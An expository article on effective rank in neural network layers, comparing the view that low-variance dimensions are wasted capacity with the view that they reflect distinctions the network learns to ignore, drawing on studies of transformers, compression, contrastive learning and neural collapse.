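# Unused dimensions in trained neural networks: wasted capacity or distinctions the model ignores

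## What effective rank measures

An artificial neural network processes an input in a series of steps called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, researchers treat this list as a vector, or point, in a 4,096-dimensional space and call it the input's representation at that layer. Over a large sample of text or images, most of the spread among a trained network's representations usually lies along far fewer directions than the layer has dimensions, and the representations hardly differ along the others. A direction here is any axis through the space, whether or not it lines up with a single neuron.

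Those other directions are the layer's unused dimensions. They are called unused only because the layer's vectors vary little along them, and researchers disagree about why. Some think they are capacity that training failed to use. Others think they are distinctions between inputs that the network has learned to ignore, as a dog breed classifier might ignore the weather in a photograph. A third view is that the network still uses many of them despite their low variance. All sides rely on measurements of effective rank, which summarizes the spread of a layer's vectors in a single number. That number depends on several choices, some of which change it drastically.

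### From vectors to a spectrum

Suppose a researcher runs N inputs through a network and writes down the representation of each at one layer, one below the other. The result is a matrix X with N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per neuron. She then centres it, which means subtracting from every column its average, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. From the centred matrix she computes the covariance matrix:

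C = XᵀX / (N − 1)

The diagonal entries of C are the variances of individual neurons, and the other entries measure how much each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions. The first is the direction in which the cloud is widest, and each later one is the widest direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance along it. The eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest as λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D, are the spectrum.

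A singular value decomposition of X finds the same directions without forming C. It yields singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which are related to the eigenvalues by λᵢ = σᵢ² / (N − 1). As *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) notes, the eigenvalues are therefore variances, while the singular values of a centred matrix are proportional to standard deviations. Choosing one or the other can change the effective rank severalfold.

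The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. If the vectors of a 4,096-wide layer all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, the rank would be 100, and every singular value after the hundredth would be zero. In practice, the singular values usually fall steeply and then continue in a long tail of small values, so the ordinary rank is at or near the maximum even when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. An effective rank gives less weight to directions with little variance. Del Giudice (2020) describes the general idea as an equivalent number, meaning the number of perpendicular dimensions of equal variance that would match the spread of the correlated variables.

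### Two formulas

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly 10. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that people prefer it to the ordinary rank because one additional tiny eigenvalue raises the ordinary rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio.

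The other common formula comes from signal processing, where Roy and Vetterli defined it in *The Effective Rank* (2007). It divides each singular value by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to one. It then takes the Shannon entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are distributed, and exponentiates it:

erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Rescaling or rotating the matrix does not change its effective rank.

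Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank for any matrix, so some people apply it to the covariance matrix and others to X itself. Roy and Vetterli's first illustration uses the covariance matrix of two strongly correlated variables, which has an ordinary rank of two and an effective rank only slightly above one. The singular values of a covariance matrix are also its eigenvalues, so following this illustration gives shares of variance. Applying the definition directly to X gives shares of standard deviation, which are always more even.

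Suppose a layer of four neurons has a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their sum is 10 and the sum of their squares is 65.5, so the participation ratio is 100 / 65.5, or about 1.53. If the entropy rank is computed from the eigenvalues, the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. If it is computed from the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, the shares are roughly 0.54, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.13.

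| Measure | Result | Share of the four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.5 | 38% |
| Entropy rank from eigenvalues | 2.0 | 51% |
| Entropy rank from singular values | 3.3 | 82% |

So the same layer looks more than half empty or mostly full, depending on the formula. In wide layers the gap can be far larger. If one direction carries half the variance and a thousand others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4, while the entropy rank is about 63 when computed from eigenvalues and about 930 from singular values. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so one large eigenvalue can cap it, while the entropy rank responds to the many small ones. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, compute both the participation ratio and the entropy rank, which they call "hard" and "soft" rank. They use eigenvalues for both, whereas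 Wang and colleagues use singular values, so percentages from the two papers can't be compared.

There is some reason to prefer eigenvalues to the singular values of X if effective rank is to be read as a count. Roy and Vetterli base that reading on a theorem by L. L. Campbell, which shows that, over many independent random vectors, the effective rank is the average number of significant coefficients needed to describe each one. The derivation uses each direction's share of the variance. If singular values are used instead, the count describes activations spread more evenly across directions than those the layer produced. The singular-value version is still a usable index of spread, and it reflects low-variance directions that the participation ratio misses.

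### Activations and weights

Most recent measurements come from transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector an attention output, which carries information from other tokens, and an MLP output, which a component called a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network, computes from each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The effective rank depends on which vector a researcher measures. Wang and colleagues put attention outputs at around 60% of full rank, and MLP outputs and the residual stream at around 90%.

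All of those figures describe activations, the vectors that a network produces when it runs, so they depend on the network's input. Wang and colleagues measured a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on two bodies of text, using the same weights. The residual stream had an effective rank of 2,000 on computer code from GitHub and 3,140 on a broad collection of Chinese text. (The attention output barely changed, at 2,410 and 2,356.) By this measure, more than a thousand dimensions that looked unused on the code were used on the Chinese text, so a dimension can be called unused only with respect to particular data.

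Computing the rank of a weight matrix requires no data. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models and computed the effective rank of each one's unembedding from its singular values. They found that the final-layer activations had a higher effective rank, which varied much less from model to model and was barely related to that of the unembedding. An unembedding with very low effective rank is therefore poor evidence that the model's representations also have low effective rank.

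Weights and activations are still connected, and Wang and colleagues write the connection down. If a layer's output is O = ZW, where Z holds the vectors going in and W the weights, then the variance of O along a unit direction e is

Var(Oe) = Var(Zv̂) · ‖We‖²

where v̂ is the unit vector that points along We. An output direction can be quiet because the incoming vectors do not vary along v̂, or because the weights shrink whatever variation arrives. The spectrum of O alone cannot separate the two cases. Nor does effective rank record which directions are in use. As Kulkarni and colleagues observe, it depends on magnitudes only, so two matrices with the same singular values get the same score however differently their vectors point.

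### Curved data

Effective rank also differs from intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways a point can move while staying within the data. For example, a network might take only a temperature as input and have a hundred neurons that each respond to a different narrow range of temperatures. As the temperature rises, the representation moves along a curve, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But the curve turns toward a new axis every few degrees. Over the whole temperature range, the representations vary about equally in nearly a hundred directions, so the participation ratio is close to 100.

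Chun and colleagues call the two quantities local and global dimensionality. To estimate local dimensionality, they compute a participation ratio for the points inside a small ball around a data point, average over many such balls, and then shrink the radius. On noisy artificial data from neurons with sine-shaped responses, their method recovered the true local value. TwoNN, a popular alternative based on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, gave estimates that were much too high. Claims about unused dimensions concern the global measure. An intrinsic dimension of ten in a layer of 4,096 neurons does not mean that 4,086 directions are unused, because a curved sheet can extend into many of them.

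### Too few inputs

A matrix with N rows has at most N nonzero singular values, or N − 1 after centring. A researcher who runs 500 sentences through a layer of 4,096 neurons therefore cannot find an effective rank above 499. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports effective ranks computed for each batch and then averaged, so the number of tokens in a batch limits them in the same way, and averaging over more batches does not raise that limit.

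The bias begins well before the ceiling. Chun and colleagues trace it, for the participation ratio, to a detail of the arithmetic. The denominator amounts to an average, over all pairs of inputs, of how strongly their two vectors overlap. The usual calculation includes each input paired with itself, and a vector overlaps perfectly with itself. With few inputs these self-pairs make up a sizeable part of the average, the denominator swells and the ratio drops. To first order the shortfall is about

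γ(γ − 1) / (Pψ)

where γ is the true value, P is the number of inputs, and ψ equals 1 if all the vectors have the same length and is smaller otherwise. (A matching term covers neurons, for experiments on brains that record only some of them.) With 1,000 inputs and vectors of equal length, a true value of 50 would come out only 2.5 too low. A true value of 500 would come out some 250 too low, though at that size the approximation is itself rough. High-dimensional layers suffer most, which is awkward when the question is whether a layer is low-dimensional.

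Leaving out the self-pairs fixes this. Chun and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they kept only 48 sentences per language, the standard estimate fell substantially short, while the corrected one held steady. The standard estimate still preserved the overall rise and fall from layer to layer. Using a very large sample also works. Wang and colleagues used 10 million vectors for each measurement, and when they repeated one measurement five times on fresh text, the effective rank averaged 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

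### A few enormous values

The other distortion persists even with more data. In many language models, a small number of tokens, often just the marker that opens a text, have extremely large values in a few coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) find in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that these "massive activations" produce nearly constant vectors that persist across layers and act like extra parameters of the model. These vectors can dominate the spectrum of a text's activations even though they hold little information about the text.

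Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that they must. Let M be the squared length of the one huge vector, R the summed squared lengths of all the others, and α a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the others align with it. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Projecting every vector onto the direction of the huge one gives a sum of squares equal to M + αR. The top singular direction maximizes this sum, so its value is at least M + αR. If M is 99 times R, at least 99% of the total falls on a single direction, even if the remaining vectors fill the space evenly. In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the entropy of the spectrum fell to 0.02, which means nearly all of the total fell on one direction. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the first MLP's contribution to the opening token, the huge vector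 never formed and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5.

Wang and colleagues studied the closely related Llama 3.1 at the same size and found an effective rank of 3,611 out of 4,096 in the residual stream of a middle layer. Differences in method could explain nearly all of the contrast with the result from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. Wang and colleagues centred their data, pooled millions of tokens, used singular values and removed extremely long vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues analysed one text at a time, left the data uncentred, used squared singular values and kept the extremely long vector. Claims that a language model's middle layers are "compressed" or nearly full are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these choices were made.

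### Erased, faint and disconnected

Even a careful measurement of effective rank doesn't show whether a representation reflects a particular distinction between two kinds of input. Probes and ablations address that more directly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on representations to test whether the distinction can be read from them. An ablation removes a direction, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over the data, to see whether the network's output changes.

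These tools can separate three conditions that could each be described as the network ignoring a distinction. A distinction is erased if no decoder can recover it from the representation. It is faint if a decoder can recover it but it accounts for very little of the variance, and disconnected if a decoder can recover it but removing it leaves the output unchanged. A distinction can be both faint and disconnected. Erasure is the hardest to establish, because a failed probe shows only that one type of decoder failed.

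The four-neuron layer shows how little effective rank reveals about a faint distinction. Suppose we add a fifth neuron that is +0.1 for half of the inputs, say questions, and −0.1 for the other half, statements. A probe could tell the two apart without error, but the new direction has a variance of only 0.01, about a thousandth of the total, and raises the participation ratio only from 1.527 to 1.530. Finding out whether the network uses the fifth neuron requires an ablation, because neither the probe nor the ratio can show this.

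A low effective rank means that variance is concentrated in a few directions over a given set of inputs, but it does not explain why. Training may have left the rest of the space unused, or it may have removed differences that did not matter to the task. The low-variance directions may also still carry information that the output depends on.

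## The view that unused dimensions are wasted capacity

On the simplest reading, a low effective rank is a sign of wasted capacity. People choose the width of a network's layers before training, largely by rule of thumb. A transformer's feed-forward network maps each token's vector into a wider hidden layer and back. That hidden layer is 4 times as wide as the residual stream in GPT-2 and about 2.67 times as wide in Llama. Jha and Reagen point out that the multiple varies from about 2.4 to 5.8 across the Qwen models, with little theory behind any of these numbers. Feed-forward networks can hold two thirds of a model's parameters, so if most of their width carries almost no variance, a lot of memory and computation may be contributing very little.

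A low-variance dimension is wasted if the network could have used it to represent something worth representing but did not learn to do so in training. The best evidence of such waste comes from researchers who widened, trimmed or retrained networks to see whether the low-variance dimensions mattered.

### Widening a layer

Jha and Reagen trained Llama-style models with roughly 70, 130 and 250 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They gave each size eight different feed-forward widths, from one to eight times the width of the residual stream, and computed both the entropy rank and the participation ratio of the hidden activations. Then they fitted a power law to each:

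rank ∝ D^β

Here D is the width of the hidden layer. If β is 1, doubling the width doubles the rank, and if β is 0.5, it raises the rank by only 41%. β ranged from about 0.87 to 1.07 for the entropy rank and from about 0.41 to 0.60 for the participation ratio. In the 250-million-parameter model, widening the hidden layer from 768 to 6,144 neurons raised the entropy rank from 221 to 1,777, almost exactly in proportion, while the participation ratio rose only from 20 to 80.

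Jha and Reagen conclude that extra width mostly adds a long tail of low-variance directions, while the number of strong directions levels off early. They also argue that the widths in common use are too large. They base this on the harmonic mean of the two ranks, which stays low if either rank is low. They say that each additional unit of width raises this mean by less once the width exceeds about 2.67 to 4 times that of the residual stream.

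Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. The participation ratio fluctuates so much that the fitted exponents are very uncertain. In the largest model, it is 65 at twice the residual stream's width, 23 at six times and 80 at eight times. That model's exponent is 0.41 plus or minus 0.67, a range that includes both no growth and fully proportional growth. The combined measure peaks at seven or eight times the residual stream's width in all three model sizes, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau after four times.

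Wider layers also improved the models. In one stable version of the 250-million-parameter model, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text) fell from 28.9 to 25.1 and then 24.3 as the hidden layer grew from one to 2.67 to four times the width of the residual stream. Some improvement is unsurprising because a wider layer has more parameters, but the result suggests that the low-variance directions were of some use.

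In the same experiments, Jha and Reagen moved a normalization step to after each block of the 250-million-parameter model, and the wider versions failed. Nearly all the variance fell onto one or two directions, and perplexity rose from 27 in the narrowest version to more than 1,400. Normalizing the feed-forward weights prevented the collapse, and the wider models then beat the narrow one, as one would expect if unused dimensions were wasted capacity. But instability may have caused both the collapse and the bad predictions, and Jha and Reagen say that their work does not prove causation.

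### Trimming a layer to what the data reach

An earlier attempt to measure unused capacity started from the weights. The weight matrices of trained networks usually look close to full rank, but Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks* that this is misleading, because some of a matrix's rank can come from directions in which no input ever points.

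Their method works one layer at a time. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W to give outputs Y = XWᵀ. A singular value decomposition of X finds a subspace S that contains most of the inputs' squared length, and a decomposition of Y finds a subspace T that does the same for the outputs. Garg and colleagues then build two projections. P_S keeps the part of a vector that lies inside S and deletes the rest, and P_T does the same for T. Placing one on each side of the weights gives a trimmed matrix:

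W′ = P_T W P_S

The trimmed matrix behaves almost like the original on real data, because it has lost only its response to inputs that hardly occur and its ability to produce outputs that hardly occur. If e_S and e_T are the shares of squared length that the two subspaces retain, the squared error is at most

(1 − e_T)‖Y‖² + (1 − e_S)‖X‖²‖W‖²

Garg and colleagues call the rank of W′ the utilized rank. To find it, they search for the smallest S and T that each reduce validation accuracy by no more than about 0.1%.

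They tried this on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In ViT-B/16, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the average layer's rank fell from 94% of its maximum to 35%. In the larger ViT-L/16, it fell from 81% to 20%. The trimmed ViT-L/16 matched the original accuracy of 79.5% with a quarter of the parameters.

The trimmed network reached that accuracy only after fine-tuning. Small losses at each layer add up in a deep network, so Garg and colleagues trained the trimmed networks further to make up for them. They kept the rank low during this training, so a network of that rank can do the task, but the original network may still have made some use of the dimensions they removed.

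Other results in the paper fit the idea that many networks are too big for their task. Garg and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG11 (9 million parameters) and VGG19 (20 million), on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each network used only about 2.5 million parameters. The VGG networks' utilization was 10 to 20% higher on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. DeiT-Tiny, a deliberately small vision transformer, used most of its rank (86% in the paper's table, 99% in its text).

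A vision transformer pretrained on a broader task, with only its final layer fitted to ImageNet, had a utilization of 69%, about twice that of a model trained on ImageNet alone. Utilization fell when the whole network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, especially in the later layers. The architecture can therefore use much more of its width when training requires it. This suggests that the unused dimensions in an ImageNet model are spare capacity, but the result would be the same if the network had learned to ignore whatever the ImageNet classes don't require.

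### Attention outputs

For large language models, the clearest evidence of unused dimensions comes from attention. Wang and colleagues measured effective ranks of around 60% for attention outputs and 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. To check how many directions the model needs, they deleted the attention output of a middle layer in Llama-3.1-8B, which made the model's predictions worse. They then restored the output one singular direction at a time, starting with the largest.

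Restoring 39.1% of the directions, or about 1,600 out of 4,096, recovered more than 99% of the performance the model had lost to the deletion, without retraining. At least at a single layer, the other attention directions could therefore be removed with almost no loss. But MLP outputs needed 95.3% of their directions to pass the same mark, and the residual stream needed 96.9%, so few directions outside attention could be removed this way.

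The difference seems to depend heavily on the attention layer's output projection matrix. Each head in the layer gathers information from other tokens and produces a short vector. The layer joins these vectors end to end, and the output projection maps the result into the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found that this projection further reduces the number of directions the heads' output occupies. Their intuitive explanation is that the heads' dimensions in a standard attention layer add up to exactly the width of the residual stream, so whenever two heads write to overlapping directions, some other direction goes unused. They suggest that future architectures might benefit from counteracting this, but they did not build such an architecture.

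### Dead features

Wang and colleagues connect the unused directions to dead features in sparse autoencoders, a practical problem in interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. They hope that each direction, or feature, will correspond to a recognizable concept. Many features are dead, meaning they never activate on any input.

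In a published set of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found that layers with lower effective rank had more dead features. They attribute this to training that starts from random directions. When activations barely use many of the dimensions, a random direction lies largely in those dimensions and is unlikely to match any real activation. They therefore projected the starting directions onto the part of the space that the activations occupy. Together with an optimizer suited to features that fire rarely, this cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of a million features. They describe the correlation as strong but say its underlying cause is unresolved.

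A rival explanation has since appeared. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, noticed that identical autoencoders had almost no dead features on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They trace the difference to activations that sit far from the origin. For a feature with direction w and an activation x whose average over the data is μ, the feature's response before any threshold is

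w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If μ is large and w points away from it, the response is always negative and the feature never fires. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of the mean divided by the typical spread around it. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of features that start out dead for this reason is Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. When γ is 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, the formula gives 39%. Other features respond positively but still die, because autoencoders of this kind keep only the few largest responses to each input.

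Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.89 with the share of features dead at the start. Subtracting the mean reduced that share from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues studied residual streams, where Wang and colleagues had found little low-rank structure, so the two explanations mostly apply to different activations. Low rank does matter in some of the models Simon and colleagues examined. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of features were dead at the start even after centring. Dead features can still arise without any unused dimensions, so counting them is a poor way to measure idle capacity.

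### Collapse in contrastive learning

Describing dimensions as under-used goes back to research on image models that learn without labels. In contrastive learning, a program makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it. Training pulls the network's vectors for the two copies together and pushes its vectors for different pictures apart. The pushing keeps the network from satisfying the objective by giving every picture the same vector, and one might expect it to spread the vectors over all the available dimensions.

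Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on ImageNet. When they examined its 128-dimensional output, they found that about 30 of the singular values had dropped to zero. In a Meta AI post, *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), two of the researchers described this as a sign that contrastive learning "may not make full use of model capacity" and so stores less information than it could. Neither the paper nor the post treats every loss of dimensions as a fault, and the post describes discarding noise as part of the purpose of training.

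Jing and colleagues identify two causes, which they work out for simple linear networks. The first is alteration that is too strong. With a single weight matrix W, and holding the statistics of the data fixed, training follows

W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt), where X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

Σ₀ describes how much different pictures vary in each direction, and Σ₁ how much the alterations vary. The weights grow in directions where the pictures vary more, but where the alterations vary more, X is negative and the weights shrink exponentially towards zero. For instance, if the recolouring changes a picture's colours more than colours differ between pictures, the network loses its sensitivity to colour. The training objective favours this loss, so it is odd to call it waste.

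The second cause fits the idea of waste much better, because it operates even where the pictures vary more than the alterations in every direction. With two weight matrices in a row, Jing and colleagues show that their singular directions line up during training. Each matching pair of singular values then grows according to

dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂²a and dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁²a

where a is positive and measures how much there is to gain along that direction. The growth rate depends on the current size. If both values start at 0.1, they grow a thousand times more slowly than if both had started at 1, even with the same a. So a direction can stay almost empty merely because it started small, although the objective would reward filling it.

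The collapse also seems to reduce accuracy. Researchers usually place a small extra network, called a projector, between the representation and the contrastive objective, and discard it after training. When Jing and colleagues trained without a projector, the representation collapsed, and a linear probe trained on it classified 51.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A linear projector raised this to 61.1% and a nonlinear one to 66.5%, and both prevented the collapse. Applying the objective to only part of the representation, without a projector, also prevented the collapse, and the probe reached 62.7%. A projector changes more about training than the rank, so comparing results with and without one does not isolate the effect of the extra dimensions. The best linear projectors were themselves low-rank, which suggests that collapse in the projector's output does little harm if the representation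 does not collapse.

### The objection from superposition

Many interpretability researchers believe that networks have fewer dimensions than they need. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. If dimensions are so scarce that features have to share them, it seems odd that any would go unused.

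*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied how this sharing arises by training tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The results depended on the features' importance, which is how heavily the training objective penalizes mistakes on a feature, and their sparsity, which is how often a feature is absent. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were rarer, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were rarer still, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping features interfere only when they occur together, which rare features seldom do.

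In this model, whether the network represents a feature depends on the feature's importance and sparsity as well as on the number of dimensions available. A network can pack many rare features into shared dimensions and still leave out a common feature of low importance, because the common one would interfere with the others almost constantly.

This does not fully answer the objection, because leaving out a feature is different from leaving a dimension empty. With a spare dimension, the toy network could represent the next most important feature without any interference. Leaving the dimension empty would be optimal only if no remaining feature had any importance, and the dimension would then hardly be wasted. The wasted-capacity view needs a different explanation, one for why training fails to learn useful features that remain. One candidate is the slow growth of small singular values that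 Jing and colleagues describe.

The objection is weaker when applied to attention outputs, because several components write to the residual stream, which can be crowded even if one of them uses only part of it. The superposition hypothesis is also still debated, and Wang and colleagues note that the success of sparse autoencoders does not directly test it.

### Free removal and useful filling

If unused dimensions are wasted, removing them should cost nothing. A large body of work on low-rank compression bears on this, since its aim is to make language models smaller by discarding the weak directions of their weight matrices. The usual method replaces a matrix of m rows and n columns with the product of two thin matrices that share r directions. Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini (2025), in *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection*, give the fraction of parameters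 that remains:

r(m + n) / mn

For a square matrix, this means keeping half the directions doesn't reduce the number of parameters, and reducing it by 20% requires discarding 60% of the directions. If most directions were unused, discarding even that many should do little harm.

It usually isn't. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Dynamic Rank for Compressing Large Language Models*, developed a method that takes account of the activations and keeps more directions where the effective rank is higher. At a 20% saving, it outperformed the competing methods that they tested, but the losses against the uncompressed models were still considerable:

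| Model and measure | Uncompressed | 20% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity on WikiText-2 | 5.68 | 7.45 |
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity on C4 | 7.34 | 13.73 |
| Llama-3-8B, perplexity on WikiText-2 | 6.14 | 13.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, perplexity on C4 | 9.47 | 44.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on seven reasoning tests | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Mi and colleagues used text from WikiText-2 to decide which directions to keep, and the damage on C4, which they did not use for this, is much worse. Directions that look expendable on one kind of text evidently matter on another. (For LLaMA-7B, the paper prints an uncompressed average accuracy of 0.47, which would make the compressed model's 0.49 an improvement. The seven scores in that row actually average about 0.52.)

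Results from LLaMA-7B suggest that effective rank is a poor guide to how many directions a model needs. The model's query and key matrices, which determine which tokens an attention head draws on, had effective ranks of only 6 to 33 in the pairs of layers that Mi and colleagues list. Under their method, a 20% saving works out to about 2,200 directions per pair on average. Performance was best when they moved 30% of these to the value matrices, which determine what information the head passes on. Moving 45% raised perplexity slightly, from 7.45 to 7.54. So directions somewhere beyond the thousandth still made a small difference, even though the matrices' effective rank was a few dozen at most.

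Defenders of the wasted-capacity view can reply that these losses partly reflect crude methods, and newer methods lose less. *SAES-SVD* (2026) reports an accuracy drop of under 0.03 on LLaMA-7B with only 60% of the parameters left. *AA-SVD* (2026) reports a gap of 3.4% with 80% left, using an extra step called weight remapping. But *AA-SVD* also reports that SVD-LLM, an established compression method, breaks down on two Llama 3 models when only 60% of the parameters remain. Compression also removes much more than unused dimensions, because it can't save any parameters without removing directions that the data use. The trimming experiments on vision transformers and attention outputs are fairer tests of the view, and they came closer to removing dimensions without loss, in one case after fine-tuning and in the other at a single layer.

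The view also predicts that spreading variance into the idle dimensions should make the network better at something, without harming what it already does, because useful features would gain room that training never gave them. The contrastive models that improved with a projector fit this prediction, as do the wide language models that recovered once Jha and Reagen normalized their weights. But both changes affected much more than the rank. A stricter test would raise the rank without changing the rest of training, then check whether the newly filled directions carry information that the network uses.

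## The view that unused dimensions are distinctions the network ignores

Unused dimensions may reflect distinctions that a network has learned to ignore. A network that sorts dogs by breed has to give the same answer for a beagle in the rain and a beagle in the sun, and it can do so by giving the two pictures nearly the same vector. Hardly any direction in the layer then varies with the weather. On this view, low effective rank is a result of learning the task, because part of learning is giving similar vectors to inputs that need the same answer.

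There is some evidence that this kind of insensitivity helps. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers whose outputs changed less when a picture was slightly deformed tended to be more accurate. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small local filters, learned this insensitivity during training, but fully connected networks became more sensitive to deformations. The link between insensitivity and accuracy is only a correlation, and a well-chosen architecture might improve both.

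### Neural collapse

The most extreme merging occurs in classifiers that researchers keep training after the training errors have reached zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three standard architectures through this stage on seven datasets and found the same pattern, which they named neural collapse. (Model collapse is something else: *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as a failure of generative models that feed on their own output.)

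In the last layer before the output, the vectors of all the training images in a class gather around a single point, the class mean. The output weights line up with these means, and the network ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest mean. To track the gathering, Papyan and colleagues compare two covariance matrices. Σ_W describes how vectors vary around their own class mean, and Σ_B how the class means vary around the overall mean. With C classes, the measure is

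Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Tr adds up the diagonal entries, and † marks a pseudoinverse, which acts like division but skips directions in which the class means do not vary. The result compares the variance within classes to the variance between them, and it falls towards zero as the classes collapse. It leaves out within-class variance in the skipped directions, so it can be zero even if the classes still vary there.

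The class means approach the corners of a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. The corners are all equally far from the overall mean and from each other. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two corners, seen from the overall mean, is −1/(C − 1). With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

A simplex with C corners fits into C − 1 dimensions, because the vectors from its centre to its corners add up to zero, so any C − 1 of them determine the last. After full collapse, a ten-class network with 512 neurons in its last layer therefore has variance along at most 9 directions, which leaves 503 unused. If the classes are equally large, the 9 directions have equal variance, so the participation ratio and both versions of the entropy rank are exactly 9. These 9 directions are enough because the task is only to identify which of ten classes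 a picture belongs to, so the unused directions are not a fault.

Real networks only approach this state, and researchers disagree about how closely. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the researchers behind the original work said that test images also collapse, but much more slowly. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 as an example where collapse does not occur on test images. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance, both on new examples of the same task and on other tasks. The worse performance on other tasks is easy to explain if collapse removes distinctions that those tasks need. The worse performance on the same task is harder to reconcile with the idea that a network gets better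 by ignoring what doesn't matter.

The C − 1 limit also does little to explain unused dimensions in language models. These models predict one of tens of thousands of tokens, but their layers have only a few thousand dimensions, so the number of possible answers does not force any dimension to be unused.

### How training drops a direction

Neural collapse describes the end state of training. Training can reach this state through weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks every weight unless the gradient from the data counteracts it.

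Consider a single path through a linear network with two layers. The first layer multiplies the input by a and the second multiplies the result by b, so the strength of the whole path is w = ab. Let s be the strength that would minimize the error without any penalty. A large s means that the distinction carried by this path helps a lot with the task. If the weight decay has strength L, training minimizes

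(s − ab)²/2 + L(a² + b²)/2

Many pairs of a and b have the same product, and the penalty is smallest when the two are equal, because a² + b² is never less than 2ab. Both are then √w, so the penalty is Lw and the quantity to minimize becomes

(s − w)²/2 + Lw

Its slope is w − s + L. If s is greater than L, the minimum is at w = s − L, where the slope is zero. If s is L or less, the slope is positive for every w above zero, so the minimum is at w = 0 and the path disappears.

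The table gives the result for three distinctions with L = 0.5. For comparison, it includes a one-layer network, where the penalty is Lw²/2 and the minimum is at s/(1 + L).

| Signal strength s | Learned strength, one layer | Learned strength, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 |

The two-layer network does not represent the third distinction, although it was real and weakly useful. Learning it at full strength would have reduced the error term by 0.02 but added 0.1 to the penalty. A one-layer network still represents it, because the penalty there is on w² rather than w, and so becomes negligible relative to the reduction in error as w approaches zero.

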